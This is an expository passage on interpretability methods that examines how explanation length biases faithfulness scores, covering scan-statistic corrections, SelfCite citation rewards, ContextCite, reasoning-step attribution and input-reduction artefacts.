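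The objection does identify something the score leaves out, the effect of removing the region. In a photograph of seals that Dabkowski and Gal examined, a small region with part of one seal's face was enough for over 90 percent confidence, but removing the evidence for "seal" took a much larger region. They wanted explanations that pass both tests and trained their method on both, but their score measures confidence only when the region is kept.

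## Can a window be judged against others of the same length?

Dividing a drop by √|w| puts windows of different lengths on the same scale only if the drops behave like independent random noise. Measuring the typical drop for each length is more direct. If most forty-second windows in the stress recording lowered the probability by about 0.40, a drop of 0.45 would be ordinary for that length, while a drop of 0.40 might be exceptional for a five-second window. The ranking then depends on how unusual each drop is for its window's length.

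### From drops to standard scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the sizes to compare.
2. At each size, replace windows at random positions, one at a time, and record the drops.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the drops at each size.
4. Convert each candidate's drop to a standard score:

z(w) = (D(w) − mean drop at size |w|) / standard deviation at size |w|

For a recording of 640 samples, someone might compare seven window sizes, doubling from 5 to 320. Testing 100 windows at each size takes 700 runs of the model plus one for the original, compared with 74 for a map that uses a single window length. A hundred independent windows would give the mean to within about a tenth of a standard deviation, but windows of 320 samples overlap so heavily that 100 of them contain much less information.

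A percentile is an alternative to the standard score. It needs no assumption about how the drops are distributed, but the number of samples limits its precision. *Sparsity-based Feature Selection for Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (2022) compares a chosen set of hospital measurements with 100 random sets of the same size, using the formula

(random sets that score at least as high + 1) / (random sets + 1)

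The lowest possible value is 1/101, so this percentile can't separate two candidates that both beat every random set.

In the twelve-step recording, a simple baseline for a window of size k is k steps drawn at random without replacement. Because the effects add up, the exact figures follow from the single-step costs:

| Window | Size | Drop | Mean drop of random sets | Standard deviation | Standard score | Random sets with at least this drop |
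|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.24 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 1.89 | 8.3% |
| B | 3 | 0.54 | 0.215 | 0.139 | 2.33 | 1.8% |
| C | 7 | 0.81 | 0.502 | 0.159 | 1.95 | 7.1% |
| E | 12 | 0.86 | 0.860 | 0 | none | 100% |

B ranks first on both measures, and neither requires choosing a penalty weight. E has no standard score because there is only one way to draw twelve steps from twelve. Its drop equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

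This method still uses a penalty weight, but the weight is calculated from the recording. Subtracting the mean drop of random sets is the same as subtracting 0.072 per step, the average effect of a step. A linear penalty selects B when λ is between 0.0675 and 0.15, so 0.072 is only just inside the range.

### Shuffled steps and real windows

Randomly drawn steps are a poor model of real windows, whose drops vary more because neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other. Suppose the effects of adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance. The standard deviation for long windows is then about three times as large as for randomly drawn steps, so a window that scores 6 against randomly drawn steps scores about 2 against real windows.

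*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (2014) reports the same problem in a test of whether the binding sites of 47 transcription factors fall inside one type of DNA region more often than expected by chance. One baseline scattered the sites at random, and the other preserved the distances between them. Whenever the two disagreed, the one that preserved the distances gave the higher p-value, meaning weaker evidence against chance.

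Using real windows as the baseline in the twelve-step recording nearly eliminates B's lead. B scores 1.93, while A and C both score 1.89. C's baseline rises from 0.502 to 0.607 because the strong steps are near the middle, where more windows cover them. Windows of ten or eleven steps now have no score either, since every window of those lengths contains all four strong steps and causes the same drop.

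B is also being compared partly with itself, since four of the other nine three-step windows share steps with it. Leaving those four out raises its score to 3.30. We can't make the same adjustment for C, because every other seven-step window overlaps it.

Percentiles among the real windows of one recording have a worse flaw, because the best window of each size ranks above all the others of that size and its percentile depends only on how many there are. A is the best of 12, B the best of 10 and C the best of 6, so A, the shortest, comes first wherever the evidence is. Adding windows from comparable recordings to the baseline would help with both problems.

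### Why the best short window looks extreme

Searching for the highest standard score favours short windows, even when the baseline for each size is accurate. A recording of 640 samples contains 640 one-sample windows but only ten non-overlapping windows of 64 samples. Because more short windows have a chance of an extreme score, the best short window will usually score higher than the best long one, even if the recording contains only noise.

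This problem also arises in scan statistics, which are used to search a sequence for an unusual stretch, such as a period with too many events. The largest of n independent standard scores is typically close to √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. About T/|w| windows of size |w| fit side by side in a sequence of length T, so the best score at that size is roughly √(2 log(T/|w|)). Including overlapping windows hardly changes this, because their scores are similar to those of the side-by-side windows.

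| Size, out of 640 samples | Separate windows | Typical best score in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 128 | 3.12 |
| 64 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 320 | 2 | 1.18 |

Dümbgen and Spokoiny (2001), in *Multiscale Testing of Qualitative Hypotheses*, subtract this typical value from each score:

corrected score = z(w) − √(2 log(T/|w|))

Windows of different lengths can be compared by subtracting from each score what noise would produce at that length. A 5-sample window with a score of 3.3 scores only 0.18 after this correction, while a 64-sample window with a score of 2.8 has a corrected score of 0.65 and ranks higher. In a sequence of pure noise, the largest corrected score over all positions and sizes provably remains finite however short the windows become, so a single threshold can serve every size.

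The correction makes long, weak stretches easier to detect. A 64-sample stretch must be raised by about 0.45 standard deviations of the noise per sample to pass the one-sample threshold of 3.59, but only about 0.27 to pass its own threshold of 2.15. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021) reports that short windows become only very slightly harder to detect in exchange. In very long sequences, no test can do appreciably better, even one given the length of the stretch in advance. *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic* (2018) extends the correction to more than one dimension, and *Multidimensional multiscale scanning in Exponential Families* (2018) uses a penalty of nearly the same form for data that aren't normally distributed.

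In sequences of practical length, however, the correction goes too far. The best score at a large size rests on only a few separate windows, so it varies widely around its typical value, and after the subtraction large windows produce most of the extreme results. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, conclude that the theory for very long sequences is too imprecise to show which correction works well in practice. They recommend alternatives, including one that Walther's review gives as

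√(2 log[(eT/|w|) × (1 + log|w|)²])

where e is about 2.718. This penalizes large windows more than the original does. The two formulas disagree about the twelve-step recording. Starting from the scores against random steps, the original correction puts C first (0.91, against 0.67 for B and −0.34 for A), while the revised one puts B first (−0.45, against −0.75 for A and −0.78 for C).

Twelve steps are too few for either formula, and both assume normally distributed noise. It's safer to simulate the search itself by shuffling the steps many times and recording the best window of each size. For the twelve-step recording, the exact results are:

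- Every shuffle has a single step with a drop of 0.24, so A is completely unremarkable.
- 16 percent of shuffles contain a three-step window at least as good as B.
- 27 percent contain a seven-step window at least as good as C.

B ranks first again, but about one shuffle in six does as well, so the result is much less impressive than the 1.8 percent in the earlier table. That figure was calculated as if B had been picked before anyone saw the drops.

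With a real network, rearranging the steps would destroy the recording, so the simulation would have to search other recordings. Measuring all 205,120 windows in each would be very slow. Walther describes a shortcut that tests long windows only at widely spaced start and end points, since a small shift in the edge of a long window changes little. For 640 samples, the published spacing leaves about 3,700 windows. The shortcut suits sums of noisy values, but a network that reacts sharply to a single sample could have its best window between the grid points.

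### Same-size controls in explanation research

Random selections of equal size are a common control in research on explanations, but researchers mostly use them to test a whole method or finding. DeYoung and colleagues cut rationales to the average length that people had marked in each dataset, and also reported results for random word scores. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), a study with human readers, matched random text to the rationales in both word count and number of separate pieces.

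*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a model's internal features. It switches off a chosen set of features, then an equal number of random ones, and compares the effects on the probability of a sentence. One random set per sentence is enough to test for a difference across many sentences, but it gives no standard deviation for any single sentence, so a standard score can't be calculated for that sentence.

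A stronger control also accounts for the advantage a window gets from being selected by a search. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Huang picked the five heads whose removal had the largest effect on one set of examples, then measured their effect on a separate set and compared it with 1,000 random draws of heads. The chosen heads had a far larger effect, with a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 draws can give. Luck in the first set couldn't inflate the result in the second. An explanation of one recording can't use this control because there is no second copy of the decision to test.

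Ranking stretches of different lengths against a separate baseline for each length is less common. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that does this for DNA models. The tool starts with an importance score for each letter and adds up the scores in every span of 4 to 25 letters, the default range. For each length, it calculates how often letters drawn at random would reach the same total. This takes no further runs of the model but, like the shuffled baseline, ignores the resemblance between neighbouring letters.

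A span qualifies if its p-value is below a threshold and every shorter span inside it, down to four letters, also passes. In the twelve-step recording, this rule would reject C, because steps 6 to 9 are mostly weak. When several overlapping spans qualify, tangermeme keeps the longest one, even if a shorter one is more unusual. According to its *seqlet* reference page, tangermeme then ranks the final list by p-value. This is the only step where it uses p-values to compare spans of different lengths.

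An example in tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* shows that p-values can be misleading when the baseline is built from too little data. Three motifs of nine or ten letters were inserted into a random sequence of 2,000 letters. The tool found all three, but marked only four to six letters of each. It also returned two false spans, one of which had the lowest p-value even though its total importance was −0.024, compared with 0.446 for the highest-ranked motif. The tutorial attributes the false spans to a baseline built from a single sequence with few negative scores. It also says that a p-value threshold of 0.001 requires at least 1,000 spans of the length being tested.

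### Length corrections fitted to data

Researchers can fit a line or curve to the relationship between score and length, then subtract it, instead of using a separate baseline for every size. Truong and Bepler (2025) did this in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*, where they use the probabilities a model assigns to protein sequences to predict how well altered proteins work. Some alterations add or remove amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and longer sequences tend to get lower probabilities whether or not the protein works.

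In a random sample of protein families, the logarithm of the probability fell by about 1.96 per amino acid, so they add 1.96 back for each one:

adjusted score = log probability + 1.96 × length

This is a linear length term like λ|w|, with the opposite sign because the bias runs the other way. On laboratory measurements of altered proteins, the fitted value of 1.96 was close to the best one, 2.1. But on a benchmark of harmful and harmless mutations in patients, the best value was between 0.90 and 1.20, depending on the version, and using 1.96 made the results slightly worse. The fitted slope describes the average effect of length on the score, which may not be the best correction for a particular task. Length also explained only about 75 percent of the variation in the log probabilities, and Truong and Bepler suggest that a better adjustment might depend on the protein family.

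Correcting for length can also remove real differences. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares answers that a language model wrote under instructions to be concise, neutral or verbose. Another model scored how faithful each answer was to the source documents. Concise answers scored higher on average than verbose ones. After a regression on the logarithm of answer length, the order reversed, with verbose answers at 0.824, neutral ones at 0.791 and concise ones at 0.714. The reversal is hard to interpret because the instructions largely determined the length. If being told to be concise makes a model more careful, the regression may remove some of that benefit as if it were an effect of length.

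The same risk applies to prediction drops. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) masks DNA elements of different lengths and adjusts the effects for the logarithm of length and three other properties, including the share of G and C letters. If longer elements contain more of what the model uses, the adjustment also removes part of that real difference. Regression is most convincing when length varies for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as when someone picks window sizes at random.

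### Unusual windows can still be too long

A high standard score doesn't guarantee a large drop. If windows of some size typically lower the prediction by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.001, a drop of 0.005 gets a score of 4 even though the prediction has hardly changed. Important evidence can also get low scores when it is spread evenly across a recording. If skin conductance stays high for all sixty seconds, no window stands out from others of its length, although the prediction may depend entirely on the raised level. Requiring a minimum drop would screen out windows with trivial drops, but it wouldn't produce a good short explanation for the skin conductance recording.

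A same-length baseline also doesn't account for the reader's time. A 300-sample window can be more unusual for its size than any 20-sample window and still cover nearly half of a 640-sample recording. A reader with little time still needs a size limit, and the corrected scores can then rank the windows that fit within it.

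## What happens when a language model is rewarded for large drops?

Researchers can use the prediction drop to train a model as well as to explain one. Since longer explanations tend to cause larger drops, such training may simply teach the model to give longer ones. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SelfCite* while teaching a language model to cite its sources.

Their model answers questions about long documents with numbered sentences. After each statement in its answer, it lists the numbers of the sentences that support the statement. A citation is therefore a set of one or more windows whose elements are sentences. To score a citation, they hold the statement fixed and measure how its probability changes when they give the model a different part of the document.

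### The two scores and their sum

Let r be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. The two scores are:

- drop = log p(r given C) − log p(r given C without E)
- hold = log p(r given E alone) − log p(r given C)

The first is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The second is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. When they are added together, the term for the whole document cancels:

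reward = log p(r given E alone) − log p(r given C without E)

Neither score includes a penalty for citing extra sentences. Citing an irrelevant sentence hardly changes either probability, so the reward stays about the same. Citing a sentence with a little evidence raises the first term and lowers the second, which slightly increases the reward. The reward falls only when a cited sentence makes the statement less probable.

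In the twelve-step recording, the same formula gives −0.86 for window A, 0.48 for B, 2.25 for C and 3.11 for E, so the windows again rank in order of size. The logarithm also gives weak evidence more weight when the probability without the window is already low. Going from C to E adds only 0.05 to the drop in probability but 0.87 to the reward, mainly because the probability without the window falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

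### Choosing among candidate citations

The simplest way to use the reward needs no training. For each statement, the model generates ten candidate citations, and the one with the highest reward replaces the original. Chuang and colleagues exclude candidates longer than 384 tokens unless all the text comes from a single sentence.

They compared several selection rules on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the citations. Recall measures how fully the cited text supports the statement, precision measures whether each cited passage supports it, and F1 combines the two. The lengths in the table are averages over five sets of questions, including HotpotQA.

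| Selection rule | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original citation) | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest candidate | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Drop only | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Hold only | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Sum, limit of 256 tokens | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| Sum, limit of 384 tokens | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Sum, limit of 512 tokens | 67.0 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
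| Sum, no limit | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Always choosing the longest candidate ignores the evidence, yet it improves F1 by a point because recall rises by more than precision falls. A small gain in F1 is therefore a weak sign that a method finds better sentences. But with a limit of 256 tokens, the reward raises F1 by 2.3 points while keeping citations almost the same length as the originals.

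Removing the limit adds about 28 tokens per citation and lowers F1 by 0.7. The damage is small partly because the reward is used only to choose among citations the model has already generated, an average of 4.8 per statement after removing duplicates. A search through every possible set of sentences would have many more chances to find a long citation with a high reward.

In one example, a statement draws on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report on online privacy. Citing exactly those three gets a reward of 0.578. Replacing 302 with the irrelevant sentence 305 lowers the reward to 0.547, and a five-sentence citation that includes only one of the right sentences gets 0.461. The longest citation gets the lowest reward, but the correct citation scores only 0.031 higher than the nearly correct one, so a slight gain from extra sentences could reverse their order.

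GPT-4o's judgments also measure something different from the reward. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues point out in *ContextCite* (2024) that a model can misread a sentence and make a false statement because of it. Removing that sentence would lower the statement's probability, so citing it would earn reward, but a judge would find that it doesn't support the statement. The scores in the table measure how well the citations support the answers, and are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

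### Training on the preferred citations

Generating and scoring ten candidates for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce better citations directly. They built pairs of answers from 2,000 questions. The answers in each pair make the same statements, but the preferred answer has the citations with the highest reward, while the rejected one has the original citations. They then used a training method called SimPO to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

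The preferred citations tend to be slightly longer, so the model can learn to cite more instead of learning to cite better. The results on HotpotQA, with lengths again averaged over all five sets, show how much this matters:

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 98.7 |
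| Pairs, without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Balanced pairs, 1,000 examples | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| Balanced pairs, 2,000 examples | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Balanced pairs, 4,000 examples | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| Balanced pairs, 8,000 examples | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without a correction, training made the citations worse. It also made them much longer. Selecting by reward had added about 10 tokens per citation, but training on the resulting pairs added 69. A pair shows the model that the longer citation is better, but not how much longer a citation should be. When the model imitated only the preferred answers, its citations averaged 98.7 tokens, close to the 93.4 from selection.

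Length balancing changes the rejected citation so that both citations in a pair cover the same number of sentences. Suppose the original, rejected citation covers sentences 303 and 306, and the preferred one covers 302, 303 and 306. Balancing adds a random nearby sentence, such as 309, to the rejected citation. The two citations now differ only in which sentences they cover, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. If the rejected citation is longer, the procedure randomly removes part of it instead. With balancing, F1 rose to 71.5 and citations averaged 105.7 tokens.

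Unlike balancing, a penalty in the score could change which citation the training prefers. If sentence 302 adds 0.03 to the reward and the penalty is 0.04 per sentence, the training prefers the two-sentence citation that omits this sentence, and the model learns to leave out a sentence that the statement needs. Balancing also needs no penalty weight. But it makes length neutral instead of undesirable, so it does not remove a useless sentence from a preferred citation.

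The model may also have learned from the random sentences to avoid irrelevant neighbours, which would explain part of the gain in precision. But artificial mistakes weren't enough by themselves. When Chuang and colleagues trained the model to prefer its original citations over copies shifted by 3 to 10 sentences, F1 fell to 41.6.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) shows that a length penalty can reduce accuracy in a related setting, where training rewards a model for meeting a task's requirements and penalizes long written reasoning. The penalty starts at 8,000 tokens and grows until the reward reaches zero at 16,000. With the penalty, the model's reasoning became much shorter, averaging 4,012 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 24.6 to 20.91 percent. That average is about half the length at which the penalty starts, so training shortened the reasoning far more than was needed to avoid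 the penalty. The experiment doesn't involve citations or prediction drops, so it is only indirect evidence about how a penalty would affect citations.

Even with balancing, the problem returned at 8,000 training examples. Citations grew to 195.2 tokens, longer than in the unbalanced run, and F1 was almost back where it started. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model drifts away from the answers it was trained on and overfits to biases in the pairs. One such bias could come from balancing itself, which matches the number of sentences but not the number of tokens, so the preferred citation can still be longer if its sentences are longer. Generating fresh pairs after each round of training worked better than using more pairs from the original model. Results improved over three rounds of 2,000 examples, though most of the gain came in the first.

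### Giving each sentence a weight

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, scores single sentences instead of whole citations. It removes a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average, and records the probability p of the original statement. After 32 to 256 such runs, it fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + sum of the weights of the sentences that remain

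A sentence's weight is its score. The method fits the weights with LASSO, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and sets many weights to exactly zero. This lets the method work with few runs, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect.

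λ makes the explanation sparse but doesn't correct for length. A weight of 2 adds the same penalty whether the sentence has five words or fifty. The main test doesn't correct for length either. It removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures the drop in log probability, so a method can gain an advantage by ranking long sentences first.

To compare this method with their own, Chuang and colleagues turned the weights into citations. They kept sentences with a weight of at least 1.5, merged neighbouring ones into a single span and gave each span the highest weight of any sentence in it. Using the highest weight instead of the total prevents a span from ranking first just because it is long. They then kept at most four spans, regardless of length. Over all five sets of questions, these citations had an F1 of 68.9 at 100.8 tokens, compared with 77.5 at 93.4 tokens for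 selection by reward. Selection had an advantage, though, because it started with a model that other researchers had already trained to cite.

Later methods treat length in several ways. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same linear model to single tokens, which are all the same size and need no correction. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) scores a passage by averaging the scores of its tokens. This corrects for length fully, but a long passage with one decisive sentence will get a low score. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) adds up the token scores of two competing methods within each sentence, which gives long sentences an advantage.

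*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) removes one passage at a time and converts the positive drops into shares of their total. With k passages, it counts a passage as a source of the answer when its share is at least 1/k, whatever its length. Suppose three passages have 50, 50 and 400 tokens, and every token contributes equally. Their shares are 10, 10 and 80 percent, so only the longest reaches the one-third threshold. Comparing each passage's share of the drop with its share of the tokens would treat all three alike.

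### Steps of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use similar tests to find out which steps the answer depended on. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that removes steps, measures the log probability of every later step and fits a linear model to the results. By default, it removes one step at a time and uses no penalty, so the fitted weight is the drop in log probability that removing the step causes.

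AttriCoT corrects for the length of the later step but not for the length of the removed earlier step. It averages the log probability over the later step's tokens, so that effects on long and short steps can be compared. But when several earlier steps are ranked by their effect on the same later step, averaging divides all their drops by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and a long earlier step keeps any advantage its length gives it.

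The way the method divides the text can also make steps unequal. It splits the reasoning at blank lines and, if there are more than 100 steps, merges neighbours until 100 remain. For example, 140 steps become 60 single steps and 40 merged pairs. The procedure is designed to keep lengths even when there is a choice of which steps to merge, but merged steps will still tend to be longer.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by removing up to a fifth of the earlier steps, highest-ranked first, and measuring the area under the curve of drops. On a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area was 41 to 131 percent larger than the best result from asking a language model to rank the steps. Some of this difference could come from length, because the test limits the number of steps removed, not the number of tokens. AttriCoT's area was only 3 to 19 percent larger than that of the stronger version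 of another method that also removes steps. Length is less likely to explain this difference, since neither method corrects for the length of the removed step.

The rival comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who use three measures of a sentence's importance:

- The first blocks later text from using the sentence and averages the effect over the tokens of each later sentence. Like AttriCoT, it corrects only for the length of the sentence that is affected.
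- The second averages the model's attention over every pair of tokens in two sentences, so it corrects for the length of both.
- The third has the model continue its reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, then compares the final answers. It keeps only the alternatives that differ in meaning from the original sentence. This avoids leaving a gap in the text, but it doesn't adjust for a longer sentence settling more of the argument at once.

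In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) calculate each token's influence with integrated gradients, add up the absolute values in a segment and divide by √N to correct for length, where N is the number of tokens in the segment. This only partly removes the advantage of long segments, because absolute values can't cancel each other out as random positive and negative changes do. If the average absolute influence per token is m, the total is mN and the score is m√N, so a segment four times as long with the same average scores twice as high.

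A second filter also favours long segments. Wang and colleagues discard segments whose tokens nearly all push the answer in the same direction, because they consider such reasoning shallow. A one-token segment always fails this test, while a long segment is more likely to contain effects in both directions. In their data, the important segments made up 33 percent of all segments but 45 percent of the tokens, so they were about 1.7 times as long as the others on average. They say this is because unimportant segments often repeat earlier text or break off. That may be true, but the scoring would also tend to make the important segments longer.

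Choosing longer segments didn't make the trained models write more. Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate only the important segments, and these models wrote up to 18 percent less than models trained on the full reasoning. Training on unbalanced pairs increased length, but imitating selected text doesn't have to, as was also the case with citations.

Another approach is to look for the fewest steps that still lead to the right answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, first remove any step that gives the answer away, because a step such as "The answer is 12" would be a sufficient explanation by itself. They then delete steps as long as the model still answers correctly at least four times out of five and the remaining text is reasonably probable. On mathematics problems, 18 to 31 percent of the steps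 remained on average, compared with 22 to 33 percent when they tried deletions in random order.

This method counts steps, so it treats five long steps as a shorter explanation than six brief ones. However, length may matter less here than in methods that rank steps by their drops. Nikankin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the important steps from the model's internal activity, and its predictions correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a step. *ICE* (2026) also counts steps when it compares selected reasoning with random selections, which have the same number of steps but can differ in the amount of text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, forces an answer, and credits the sentence with the change in the model's confidence, whatever the sentence's length.

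## How much faithfulness does a preference for short explanations cost?

A preference for short explanations can hide the main evidence when a sequence contains it twice. Suppose a film review has twelve sentences and a model scores it 0.90 for negative. Sentences 2 and 11 both say that the film is dull. Replacing either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other remains, but replacing both lowers the score by 0.60 and reverses the prediction. Sentence 6 is a mild complaint about the music, and replacing it lowers the score by 0.10. The other nine sentences have no effect.

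| Explanation | Size | Drop | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Sentences 2 and 11 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sentences 2 to 11 | 10 | 0.70 | 0 |

In this review, a window has to run from sentence 2 to sentence 11 to cause a large drop in the prediction. A linear penalty of λ per sentence ranks sentence 6 above that window once λ exceeds 0.067, the extra drop of 0.60 divided by the nine extra sentences. At λ = 0.07, the value that picked out the three-step cluster in the twelve-step recording, the explanation would be sentence 6, the complaint about the music. A limit of nine sentences or fewer has the same effect. The reader gets no warning that a longer window caused a larger drop, because the reported drop of 0.10 is correct.

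If an explanation can consist of separate pieces, sentences 2 and 11 together beat sentence 6 unless λ is above 0.50. However, a search that adds one sentence at a time misses this pair. It starts with sentence 6 and stops there, because adding either sentence 2 or sentence 11 doesn't improve the score. Testing every pair takes 66 model runs for twelve sentences and 204,480 for a recording of 640 samples, and a clue that appears three times would require testing triples.

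Shapley values handle repetition better because they average each sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences can be restored. Sentences 2 and 11 get 0.30 each, compared with 0.10 for sentence 6, the complaint about the music. But each copy's share shrinks as the number of copies grows. If seven sentences called the film dull, each would get less than 0.09, and sentence 6 would rank first again.

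Shanklin and colleagues describe similar problems in the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. If a model penalises an applicant when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing the factors one at a time attributes the penalty to neither. In their example of the reverse, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the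 applicant no reason to check it.

How much such an omission matters depends on the reader. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares two readers. A loan applicant needs a reasonably short list with no false leads, while a scientist studying a model of protein interactions can weed out false leads and may accept a longer explanation to avoid missing a discovery.

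### Small masks and leftover words

A short explanation can mislead by leaving out evidence, but also by including artefacts. A search for the smallest change that lowers a score can find a pattern that disrupts the network's prediction but that the network doesn't normally rely on. Fong and Vedaldi found that their search for small masks was very prone to such artefacts. In one photograph the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp edges in the sky instead of deleting a pole.

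The freedom to draw fine patterns probably contributed more to the swirls than the size penalty did, because the swirls appeared with the weights on both size and roughness at a tenth of their usual values. Fong and Vedaldi restrict that freedom by penalising roughness and by learning a coarse mask, which they enlarge and shift at random by up to three pixels during the search so that a pattern can't depend on exact alignment. They also found that blurring produced fewer artefacts than a constant colour or noise. A single window with a fixed replacement value gives the search even less freedom to create such patterns, because it can choose only where the window starts and ends.

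In text, the corresponding problem is a fragment that keeps the prediction but makes no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they called input reduction, repeatedly removing the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one reading-comprehension example, they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer from the accompanying paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

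People's score on the reading task fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when they were given the shortened questions. Other people saw each original question with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and preferred the one from input reduction only 53.7 percent of the time.

The word "did" is an excellent explanation by the sufficiency test, with a score of −0.13. It shows that the model needs very little of the question to answer it, but not which words the model used when it had the whole question. A word that survives to the end may have mattered little at the start, because the importance of the remaining words can change after each removal. In another example, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

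Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They trained the models further to give uncertain answers to the shortened inputs. Reduction then stopped at an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27 for reading comprehension, and at 2.20 instead of 1.50 for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. So some of the extreme brevity came from a correctable fault in the models rather than from the tasks.

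Later work found a related problem in Anchors, a popular method that looks for a small set of elements that preserves the prediction when the others vary. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) tested Anchors on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. They asked for explanations that would preserve the decision 95 percent of the time, but when they filled in the missing pixels with realistic values, the explanations preserved it only 66 percent of the time. Their own method reached 86 percent with the same number of pixels and 99 percent with ten pixels, so both the choice of pixels and the size of the explanation affected the result.

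### Accuracy lost by predicting from a short rationale

Occlusion doesn't change the model's accuracy, but a model trained to predict from only its own rationale can lose accuracy because it can't use the rest of the text. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that the discarded text usually contains information that is useful even if it isn't essential. It also describes a remedy that trains a second model as an opponent, to help ensure that the rationale leaves out no useful information.

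Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, measured this loss. Their system has the same two parts as that of Lei and colleagues, but it gives each whole sentence a probability of being selected. Training minimises

prediction error + β × sum over sentences of KL(selection probability, π)

Here π is a target selection probability chosen by the user, such as 0.1, β is a weight, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A linear size penalty always favours selecting less, but the KL term also discourages selection probabilities below π.

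The table compares models that read the full text with models limited to a short rationale. The scores are F1, so higher is better.

| Task | Full text | Short rationale | Short rationale, some human examples | Human-marked passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| Fact-checking | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |

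For the fourth column, people had marked the relevant passages in a quarter of the training examples, which nearly closed the gap in two of the tasks but not for film reviews. In the last column, a model that saw only the passages people had marked did better than one that saw everything, so brevity alone doesn't explain the loss. Those people may have known the right answer when choosing the passages, which would make them easier to classify, but the result suggests that much of the loss comes from selecting the wrong sentences.

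How training encourages brevity also matters. On film reviews, a model trained with a simple length penalty scored 78.6 and one trained with no pressure towards brevity scored 78.2, with both held to the same limit on sentences at test time. The second score therefore doesn't measure how well a long rationale would have worked.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Paranjape and colleagues used BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards and could read at most 512 tokens at a time, so we shouldn't expect a current model to show the same seven-point gap on film reviews.

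### How size, faithfulness and accuracy trade off

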